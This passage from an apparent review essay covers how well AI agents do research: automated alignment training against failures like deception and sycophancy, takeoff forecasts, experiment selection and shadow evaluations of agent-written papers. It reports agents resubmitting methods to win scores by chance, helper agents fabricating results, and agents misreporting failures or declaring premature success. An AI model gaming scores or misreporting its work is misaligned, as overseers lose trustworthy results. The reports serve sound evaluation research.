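A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean across them, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

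For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They averaged two and a half years' experience in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead, and each cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

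The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it worked, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, every human idea was either disqualified or failed to score above zero, which a few rounds of adjustment might have fixed.

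The agents' advantage seems to come from testing many variations, and there is little sign that they started with better ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent's method both used the model's own honest answers to train it to answer the same way under pressure as it would without pressure. They differed mainly in their refinements. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents may not need researchers' guidance on such problems, or the starting point may matter little when an agent can try so many methods.

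For each failure, the agents tended to settle on one approach from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When an extra model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning methods became more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate audits with simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

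The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so the people who chose several different benchmarks for each failure had already made an important decision about what to measure.

A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from cheating.

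They also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of improving it and raised its audit score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audits covered only the same ten failures, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of that training.

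The study cannot show how agents would do on safety problems that nobody has learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on such problems could contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss. Researchers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Agents that can try 150 methods in two days would not help if nobody could tell which methods had worked.

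### What the trend implies for forecasts

Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI does most AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) models this process to predict when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The predictions depend heavily on how quickly research taste improves as AI systems become more capable. If taste improves fast enough, that alone could make each doubling in research speed arrive sooner than the last, a scenario its forecasters call a taste-only singularity.

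Jaffe and Sherburn put their own rate into the model and kept the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, for everything else. The first row of the table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| Index points needed to double research taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
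| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

The new rate of improvement comes from a benchmark of experimental taste, but the forecasting model needs a rate for all of research taste, including the choice of problem. Using the benchmark's rate in the model assumes that experimental taste improves as fast as research taste overall.

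The assumption matters because slow progress on one part can hold back the whole. Suppose a laboratory uses half its computing time to improve scores on known problems and half to choose which problems to work on. After three doublings of experimental taste, which would take nine months on the current trend, the first half takes an eighth as long. If the laboratory gets no better at choosing problems, its total time falls to 0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.56 of what it was, so it works about 1.8 times as fast instead of 8 times. Further gains in experimental taste alone could never make it more than twice as fast as it was at the start.

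Some evidence suggests that AI systems don't improve equally fast at designing studies and choosing questions. When Hall and Myers compared AI proposals with James Snyder's papers, models caught up on study design in early 2026, but graders still found most of their questions less valuable. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations and say their forecasts are upper bounds if the parts they didn't measure improve more slowly. They also assume that the trend will continue and that a rate measured on a single GPU applies to the much larger experiments of leading laboratories. The forecasts could instead be too cautious, because companies may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste, and the agents might do better with a budget closer to what the experts cost.

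A second calculation uses an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to show how much depends on the remaining human work. If AI directs every experiment and a laboratory spends nothing on human researchers, the measured rate makes progress in AI algorithms self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in it once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. A laboratory that still pays people to choose its problems could therefore remain well short of self-sustaining progress, even if its agents choose experiments better than its staff do.

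## Choosing measurements that are noisy, slow or costly

Agents did well on fixed, scored problems partly because they could try dozens of experiments and trust the scores. A chemist testing catalysts or a grower testing greenhouse settings may get only a few attempts. Each attempt can take days or months, and the same experiment can give a different result when repeated, so they also have to decide how many attempts to use for checking earlier results.

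### The lucky reading

Suppose a laboratory wants a more active version of an enzyme, and its test has a typical random error (standard deviation) of 10 units. The laboratory measures five variants once each, then measures the two highest again.

| Variant | True activity (hidden) | First reading | Second reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 119 | 98 | 108.5 |
| B | 110 | 111 | 112 | 111.5 |
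| C | 105 | 101 | | 101 |
| D | 95 | 97 | | 97 |
| E | 90 | 84 | | 84 |

After the first round, A looks best by 8 units because of a lucky reading, but its true value is 10 units below B's. The problem gets worse with more candidates, because the highest of many readings is usually partly due to luck. If 19 variants have a true activity of 100 and a twentieth has 110, the twentieth gives the highest single reading only about 23% of the time.

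The laboratory could have used the two repeat measurements to test two more variants, either of which might have beaten B. Which use is better depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between variants. Suppose true activities vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the laboratory can afford 12 measurements. If it measures n variants r times each and picks the one with the highest average, the pick should exceed 100 by

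expected gain = 10 × m × 10 / √(100 + σ²/r),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.63 for 12 draws, 1.27 for 6 and 1.03 for 4).

| Noise (σ) | 12 variants, once each | 6 variants, twice each | 4 variants, three times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.6 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

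Repeating every measurement is worthwhile only when the noise is more than twice as large as the real differences. Repeating only the promising readings takes fewer measurements, but the laboratory then has to decide after every result which ones to repeat.

### Automated choice before language models

Scientists used algorithms to make such decisions long before language models could. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, studied baker's yeast. It started from a human-written logical model of yeast metabolism, which included reactions whose genes nobody had identified. Adam proposed candidate genes, chose yeast strains that lacked them and nutrients to add, and measured how the strains grew. The team then confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand.

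Many later systems looked for the best recipe instead of testing hypotheses. Their usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which works like this:

1. People choose what to vary, the allowed range of each variable, and the number to maximise, such as the yield of a reaction.
2. The laboratory runs a few experiments spread across those ranges.
3. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process, fits the results. For every untried recipe it gives a predicted value and an uncertainty, which is small near recipes the laboratory has tried and large far from them.
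4. An acquisition function, a formula that rewards both high predictions and high uncertainty, scores the untried recipes.
5. The laboratory runs the recipe with the highest score, adds the result to the data and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

One common acquisition function is

score = predicted value + κ × uncertainty,

where κ sets how strongly the search favours the unknown. Suppose one recipe has a predicted yield of 80% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 74% with an uncertainty of 6. If κ is 1, the first recipe wins by 82 to 80. If κ is 2, the second wins by 86 to 84.

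In 2020, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robotic chemist, a robot arm on wheels that worked at ordinary laboratory stations. Over eight days it ran 688 experiments on mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water. The chemists chose the ingredients and the ten variables to search, and Bayesian optimisation then selected which mixtures to try. It found mixtures about six times as active as the initial ones.

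A search can also save time by replacing a slow measurement with an early signal. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers predicted each battery's lifetime from its first few charging cycles. They combined these predictions with Bayesian optimisation to screen 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days. But the search will favour any designs for which the early signal is misleadingly good.

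Adam could test only hypotheses that its model of metabolism could express, and the Liverpool robot could vary only what the chemists had listed. Language models are more flexible, but they may or may not choose better when people have already defined the options.

### Re-testing too much or too little

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five language models a simulated search for a better protein. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a string of four letters. Only 7% of them work, and the simulator rejects orders for the rest. A campaign has 15 rounds of four measurements. About 15% of measurements fail at random, and the others have noise of about 7.3% of the true value. At the end, the model names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

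There were three landscapes, or tables of true values. One was invented, and the other two came from real measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that models could not answer from memory. The best candidate in each landscape has a true value of 8.76. The baseline was a scripted "guessing rule" that re-tested its current best candidate a fixed number of times each round and used the remaining measurements on candidates one letter away.

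| | Invented: re-tests | Invented: final pick | GB1: re-tests | GB1: final pick | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
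| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

On the invented landscape, the guessing rule made better final picks than all five models. On GB1, it beat every model except GPT-6.1 Sol, which it roughly matched. On PhoQ, it beat DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and roughly matched the others.

The rule had one advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after the runs, using whatever had worked best on each landscape. Without re-tests, it would have averaged 7.71 on the invented landscape, about the same as the models. The GB1 result is harder to explain this way, because the rule did best there with no re-tests.

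The best number of re-tests depends on how far apart the best candidates are relative to the noise. On the invented landscape, the top ten lie within a third of a noise standard deviation of each other, so one reading gives little information about their order. They are spread over almost three standard deviations on GB1 and almost seven on PhoQ, so one reading is usually enough.

Three models re-tested candidates far too often. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. To find out why, Karim and Keon gave the models a running summary of their readings. This changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points, so the models had probably not lost track of their results. Describing how the landscape worked also made little difference. A list of ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple statistical model, cut the share of re-tests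 by 18 to 31 points on the invented landscape. On GB1, the list raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. These models seem to re-test because they run out of new candidates to try.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. In 78% of campaigns on the invented landscape, it had measured its final pick only once. Karim and Keon replayed these campaigns, using the last round to re-test its three leading candidates, but this recovered only about 23% of what it had lost by choosing the wrong one. By that round, it had measured dozens of candidates only once and had just four measurements left.

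The models had no tools and little or no time to reason, and most are older than the models that did well on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. When two of the three models that re-tested heavily could reason before answering, both still used most of their measurements on repeats.

### A year of greenhouse experiments

The protein models could correct a bad choice in the next round, but *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates experiments that an agent cannot revise. The agent runs four greenhouse compartments for one year. It chooses six settings for each crop, such as day temperature and hours of artificial light, and the crop takes 180 days to grow. Stopping early destroys the crop. The agent doesn't know the crop variety or some properties of the greenhouse, and it learns how profitable a crop is only when that crop ends. At the end it recommends one set of settings, which is scored by profit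 per square metre in years whose weather the agent never saw.

Ding and Feng compared three low-cost language models with Bayesian optimisation on 48 simulated sites. They also scored a standard grower's setting, which requires no experiments.

| | Starting point (€ per m²) | After a year of experiments (€ per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
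| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Grower's standard setting | 29.34 | 29.34 |

After a year of experiments, the language models had roughly reached what a grower would have done without them. Bayesian optimisation started from the grower's setting, which the language models were not given, and Ding and Feng had tuned its statistical model on 788 earlier simulated crops. But it also improved more from its starting point, by €4.28 compared with €1.27 to €2.65 for the language models.

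The models nearly always planted all their crops together and waited for the harvest before planting more, so measurements taken during growth couldn't influence the next planting. The optimiser did stagger its crops, but it got no benefit from the extra measurements either. Ding and Feng also gave each campaign's evidence to other methods, and none made a significantly better recommendation from it. The likelier causes of the gap are therefore the models' starting points and the settings they tried.

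An ordinary version of Bayesian optimisation had done even worse in a pilot on eight sites. It ended €7.30 below the grower's setting, so running no experiments would have been better. It had only a handful of crops to learn from and six variables to learn about. The version that beat the language models searched only near the best setting it had already tried, and it won because people had told it where to begin and how far to look.

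The size of the gap depends on how the greenhouse is simulated. When Ding and Feng increased the heat passing between neighbouring spaces, the models' deficit shrank to about €2 or less, and one model's disappeared. Stronger models might also do better.

### Whether models use their results

Choosing the next measurement well requires learning from the last one. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether language models do this by randomly shuffling the results they received on genetics and chemistry problems. The models did just as well with the shuffled results, so they were presumably relying on what they already knew. Standard statistical methods consistently beat them.

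Newer models do respond to results, but too strongly. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five frontier models on seven sets of real measurements, including proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. On every dataset where the researchers could measure it, the models' beliefs moved too far towards new data and then tended to move back. A well-calibrated experimenter's beliefs wouldn't move in a predictable direction, because it would already have adjusted for any change it could predict.

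No model or set-up decisively beat the average statistical method across the seven datasets, but the models beat the best statistical method on two of them, a solar-cell material and a set of short peptides. Identifying the chemicals to the models gave an average benefit of about one batch of experiments, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true benefit could be zero. This information sometimes did harm. For instance, when GPT-5.4 was given the name of a certain protein, it tended to choose a family of amino acids that performed worse than average.

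The models talked about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. But among the models without tools, those that emphasized exploration most did not choose more unusual candidates. They mostly picked candidates close to those already in the prompt. Exploration recovered when Akke and colleagues removed the history of earlier results. A tool that estimated uncertainty helped only partly.

### Experiments that test an explanation

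The strongest models did better at working out why something happens than at finding the highest number. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) simulated 200 chemical reactions, each following one of 20 known mechanisms. In each round, the agent chooses the starting amounts of three substances and sees how the reaction unfolds. A program then reports how well each mechanism fits all the results so far. After five rounds, the strongest agents had identified the right mechanism more often than Bayesian optimisation or a design that spread its experiments out.

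The best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had managed its measurements badly in the protein search. The difference probably comes from the task. Models can draw on a good deal of knowledge about catalysts to reason about which conditions would distinguish two mechanisms, but the scrambled letters in the protein search gave them nothing similar to use. Bayesian optimisation was also a fairly weak baseline here, because it used only the uncertainty remaining after each experiment and no information about the mechanisms. Its first two experiments were spread out in advance, which left three to choose.

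An algorithm that could simulate all 20 mechanisms did better than every language model. Before each experiment, it estimated the expected information gain of many possible conditions and picked the condition with the highest estimate. However, researchers rarely have a complete list of possible mechanisms.

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also scored experiments by information gain, in ten simulated worlds ranging from predator and prey populations to moral judgements. The score is the gap in information gain between the experiment a model chose and the best of 100 random ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, but all the models struggled. A simple method wouldn't necessarily have done better, because picking the best of the 100 requires knowing the world's equations. Letting an AI fit statistical models to guide its experiments didn't reliably help, partly because the AI favoured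 overly simple formulas. The AI models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

In these worlds, people had written down the possible answers, or at least the variables. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) went further with Albert, a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested it in five invented worlds, each with about five rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world when running on GPT-5.5, and all the rules in a world of causes and effects when running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. With either model, it found at most three rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

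The scores are generous because they count the best of three runs and don't penalise false rules. The test included no statistical method, since an ordinary optimiser can't state a rule.

Rowstron and Chadha built an optimiser for a separate task, in which Albert mixed 40 ingredients to make the best alloy from noisy measurements. Each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. They plotted the optimiser's scores next to Albert's but didn't give a figure for the difference. Their caution that such optimisers aren't always the right answer suggests that theirs did well. Letting the models write their own code didn't automatically help. With code, Gemini 3.1 produced the best alloys on average but ran about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Some programs took so long to search for the next experiment that they ran out of time.

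### Dividing up the choices

An algorithm is usually the better choice when the variables are fixed and the goal can be expressed as a number. It can estimate how uncertain each prediction is and how much a repeat measurement would help, and the language models in these studies did both poorly. Even a small program that Karim and Keon trained from scratch on invented landscapes picked better candidates than all five language models under the same conditions. The program learned to build new candidates from its best ones, but it almost never repeated a measurement, so it had not learned when repeating one is worthwhile.

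Language models are more useful for giving the algorithm a starting point, such as candidates to test, a promising region to search, or possible explanations. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses one only for explanations. An algorithm fits each explanation to the data and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If even the best explanation fits badly, the program prompts the language model for new ones. In one simulated reaction, the equation that sharply reduced the errors was added only at the fifteenth experiment.

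Given the same number of measurements, Murphy's system predicted the results of new experiments better than a language model that chose its own experiments and made its own predictions. Part of this advantage may come from fitting equations numerically rather than from choosing better experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) summarises other evidence for combining language models with Bayesian optimisation. In one study, the combination beat Bayesian optimisation alone, especially when a language model suggested the first experiments, although in some settings the language model did as well or better on its own.

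People still need to define what can vary, how far, and what counts as success. A language model can draft these definitions, but the greenhouse pilot shows how much depends on them. People also have to decide how to treat failed experiments. If a robot spills a sample and the record shows zero activity, an optimiser will avoid that recipe and similar ones, even though the recipe is untested. If people leave failures out, the optimiser learns only about recipes that are easy to make.

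Xu and colleagues recommend independently verifying an optimiser's top-scoring candidate, since its score may be due to measurement noise. If the measurement was only a proxy, they also recommend testing the candidate in its intended use. For example, a high-scoring battery electrolyte still has to work in a battery.

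## Interpreting results and abandoning a failing approach

After getting a result, researchers have to decide whether it is real, what it rules out, whether to continue with the same approach, and when they have answered the question. Re-testing a promising candidate helps with only the first of these decisions. On a scored task, the score helps with all four, but on an open question researchers have to judge for themselves how strong their evidence is.

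### What a disappointing result is worth

The researcher who tested mirror images on a classifier found that two averages differed by 0.2 percentage points, while repeated runs of the same set-up varied by 0.5. With five runs in each group, the typical random error in the difference is

0.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.32 points,

so luck could easily explain the whole difference.

The null result is very weak evidence that mirroring doesn't help. If mirroring did add 0.2 points, an experiment this small would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in ten. This chance is called the experiment's power. A null result is almost as likely if mirroring works as if it doesn't, so a researcher who was 50% sure beforehand that mirroring helps should still be about 49% sure afterwards.

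The researcher would need about 98 runs in each group to detect a gain of 0.2 points four times out of five. If the answer isn't worth that many runs, the researcher should drop the idea and report that the question is still open. Reporting that mirroring doesn't work would be a mistake, and AI agents made a similar mistake on real research questions.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents handle these decisions when there is no score to improve. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

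The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference's anonymous reviewers, but their decisions are inconsistent. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A developer can also submit many AI papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

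Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The Personas paper examines whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old, and the question was how to build an alarm for this.

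Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, using OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools and lets it delegate work to other agents. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using Anthropic's models, a separate budget for GPUs, its own computer and access to the open web. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a serious answer. In earlier trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues barred these agents from writing up their work for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough.

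The agents could also get feedback from an AI reviewer, which read each draft with a NeurIPS review form and no other information, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

People intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable drafts. The agents surveyed the literature, did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the problem. Most of the co-authors who made predictions beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

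One author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
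| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents went wrong mainly in what they did after getting results. Their starting ideas don't seem to have caused the low scores. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, and both were impressed by the literature reviews.

### Five hours of exploration

The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without pursuing the other two.

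The agent was trying to show that training a trait into a model also changes behaviour that the training didn't cover. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim. It then confirmed the negative result on models of several sizes and on a second model family.

These repeats made the result look more solid than it was. Africa's review suggests that the effect was missing largely because the training texts were few and mostly written by the agent itself, and such effects are hard to produce even with good data. Running the same weak test on more models can show that the result is repeatable, but not that the effect doesn't exist.

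The agent's positive results had a similar problem. For example, it measured whether a model had become more cheerful mainly by counting how many of the model's words came from a list of cheerful words. But it had trained the model on cheerful text, so the model could score well just by learning those words. Africa called the measure "weak and potentially circular". The agent had also chosen its five main traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten.

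The first AI review rejected the draft with a score of 3 out of 10 and called for stronger experiments, which the agent ran. One compared its method with an alternative that adjusts a model's internal signals instead of its weights, giving both the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent rewrote the paper around the new finding.

That was honest, and most scientists would consider it good practice. But it left the agent with little to report and plenty of time to find something better. Africa observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Given an extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing one new method, which failed. By the end, it had used just over a third of its credit.

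### Six approaches in fourteen hours

The TabPFN question required an alarm that uses the model's internal workings and goes off only when accuracy falls. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such alarm could exist and committed to a paper about a negative result.

The agent tested a few signals and concluded that no signal would work, an argument Nguyen called "proof by example". It tested them mainly on data it had altered artificially, and used real changes in data only in a final set of experiments.

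How much six failures should count for depends on how good the tests were. If an approach has a probability p of working, a failed test changes that probability to

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where s is the test's power and f is the chance that a useless approach passes by luck. Suppose that each of six unrelated approaches has a 20% chance of working and that f is 5%. These numbers are made up, but they show how much the power matters.

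| | Before any tests | After six failures, power 30% | After six failures, power 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given approach works | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| Chance that at least one of the six works | 74% | 64% | 14% |

If a researcher discards six approaches after weak tests, the best guess is still that one of them works. Even strong tests of those six would give no direct evidence about a seventh approach.

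Nguyen added that, in his experience, the signals the agent tested don't work. The agent was therefore probably right to drop them, but it mistakenly treated their failure as an answer to the whole question.

The agent was more careful with individual numbers. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Across the runs, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five. They found no sign that either agent had hidden or distorted data to get a better paper. Both agents were reasonably good at judging whether a number was correct but much worse at interpreting it.

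The TabPFN agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two published methods on artificial changes but was much less accurate on real ones. Nguyen thought it was essentially a copy of earlier work.

### Reviews answered with caveats

The AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, though the TabPFN run alone went through ten rounds of revision. It identified many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. For example, it told the TabPFN agent that failing with "six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is close to Nguyen's main objection.

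The agents responded to these reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. Nguyen praised how thoroughly the TabPFN paper documented its limitations, while Africa complained that heavy hedging in the Personas paper made it hard to tell what the agent had done.

Part of the difficulty was deciding which criticisms mattered. The reviews listed fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents relied too much on the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

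These runs don't show that the AI reviewer can reliably recognise bad research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. In other tests, models that judged research proposals were often no better than chance. The AI reviewer was also a little generous, mostly giving a weak reject where the humans gave a clear one. A reliable reviewer would be valuable because agents could train against it.

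### How much two papers can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues also had to make many choices, such as which papers to use and how to read the logs. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team disclosed this, recruited co-authors with other views, and published the reviews.

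The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint about its approach as much as its quality. But the most serious objections, such as that a measure was circular, don't depend on which approach a grader prefers.

The study has no human comparison. NeurIPS rejects most papers by human researchers, and we don't know how a good doctoral student would have done with the same question and six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing time. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a discovery. A human under the same instruction might have been tempted to do the same, though probably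 not with 100 hours left.

To check whether the results were specific to one model and one program, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex. If the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it and gave it a new AI review. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out small ideas, so it began to scale up a solution only when little was left. It did find a real dataset on which to test its alarm, a clear improvement. But its experiments were still too small, and it reported another negative result with no new contribution.

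Opus 4.8 was the strongest model they could use in the main runs, partly because Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Several models released since then are stronger than Opus 4.8, so its two rejections are weak evidence about the best agents of December 2026.

### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

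Some of the same mistakes appear in tests of newer models. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

The models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other language models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

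A missing answer could mean that a model couldn't solve the problem or that it hit the limit before finishing. Re-running a few of the failures with a higher limit would have distinguished the two explanations for very little money. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake even though it was one of the models that chose experiments more efficiently than experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's scored tasks.

When Epoch AI tested newer models in November, Hong found that they often relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also reused existing ideas and preferred their own work to better work by humans. That preference gives them little reason to discard a first attempt. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the leading models now differ in how close they come to Epoch AI's standard.

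These tasks come from one organisation and include graphic design, so the averages are a poor measure of research judgement. The individual mistakes are better evidence, although a few examples don't show how common each one is.

### Other attempts at complete projects

Agents have also given up too early on tasks that do have a score. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five well-regarded machine-learning papers and removed the method each proposed. Agents received the data and scoring code and had to beat strong existing results with their own method. An agent running on GPT-5 once beat the published solution to one of the tasks, but its results were unreliable. Recurring problems included impatience, poor management of time and money, and too much confidence in weak hypotheses. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in their makers' own software showed a similar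 gap between capability and reliability.

An agent can also be too optimistic about its results. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried four times to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six agents, each handling one stage of the work. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiment. The fourth led to a paper accepted at a conference for AI-written research. One of the six problems they identified was "overexcitement", in which the agents declared success despite obvious failures. Others were weak taste in designing experiments and a tendency to drift from the planned method when it became hard to implement.

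These agents declared success too early, while the ones in the shadow evaluations declared failure too early. In both cases, the agents treated a small amount of evidence as conclusive. More caution would correct only the first error, and Opus 4.8 was already being cautious when it added caveats to its papers. Researchers avoid both errors by deciding in advance what result would be convincing and making the experiment large enough to produce it.

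Newer evaluations have tested larger parts of the research process. *InnovationEval*, another Epoch AI test, asks agents to invent a technique as useful as one in a recent paper they have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". The test has a clear measure of success, so the lack of a score can't explain the result. Unlike Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, it requires a new idea. So far, though, it compares agents with only one human technique, which may have been unusually good.

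In *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), a researcher suggests a follow-up to their own recent paper in the computational or physical sciences, so the agent only has to carry it out and write it up. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers this way. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper for research integrity, completeness and scientific quality. Only 21 passed on integrity, which includes whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs, and none passed on all three. A paper had to meet every requirement to pass, so one misplaced number could fail it. Even so, agents that report numbers they can't trace back to an experiment will have trouble deciding what to do next.

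### Judgement, persistence or software

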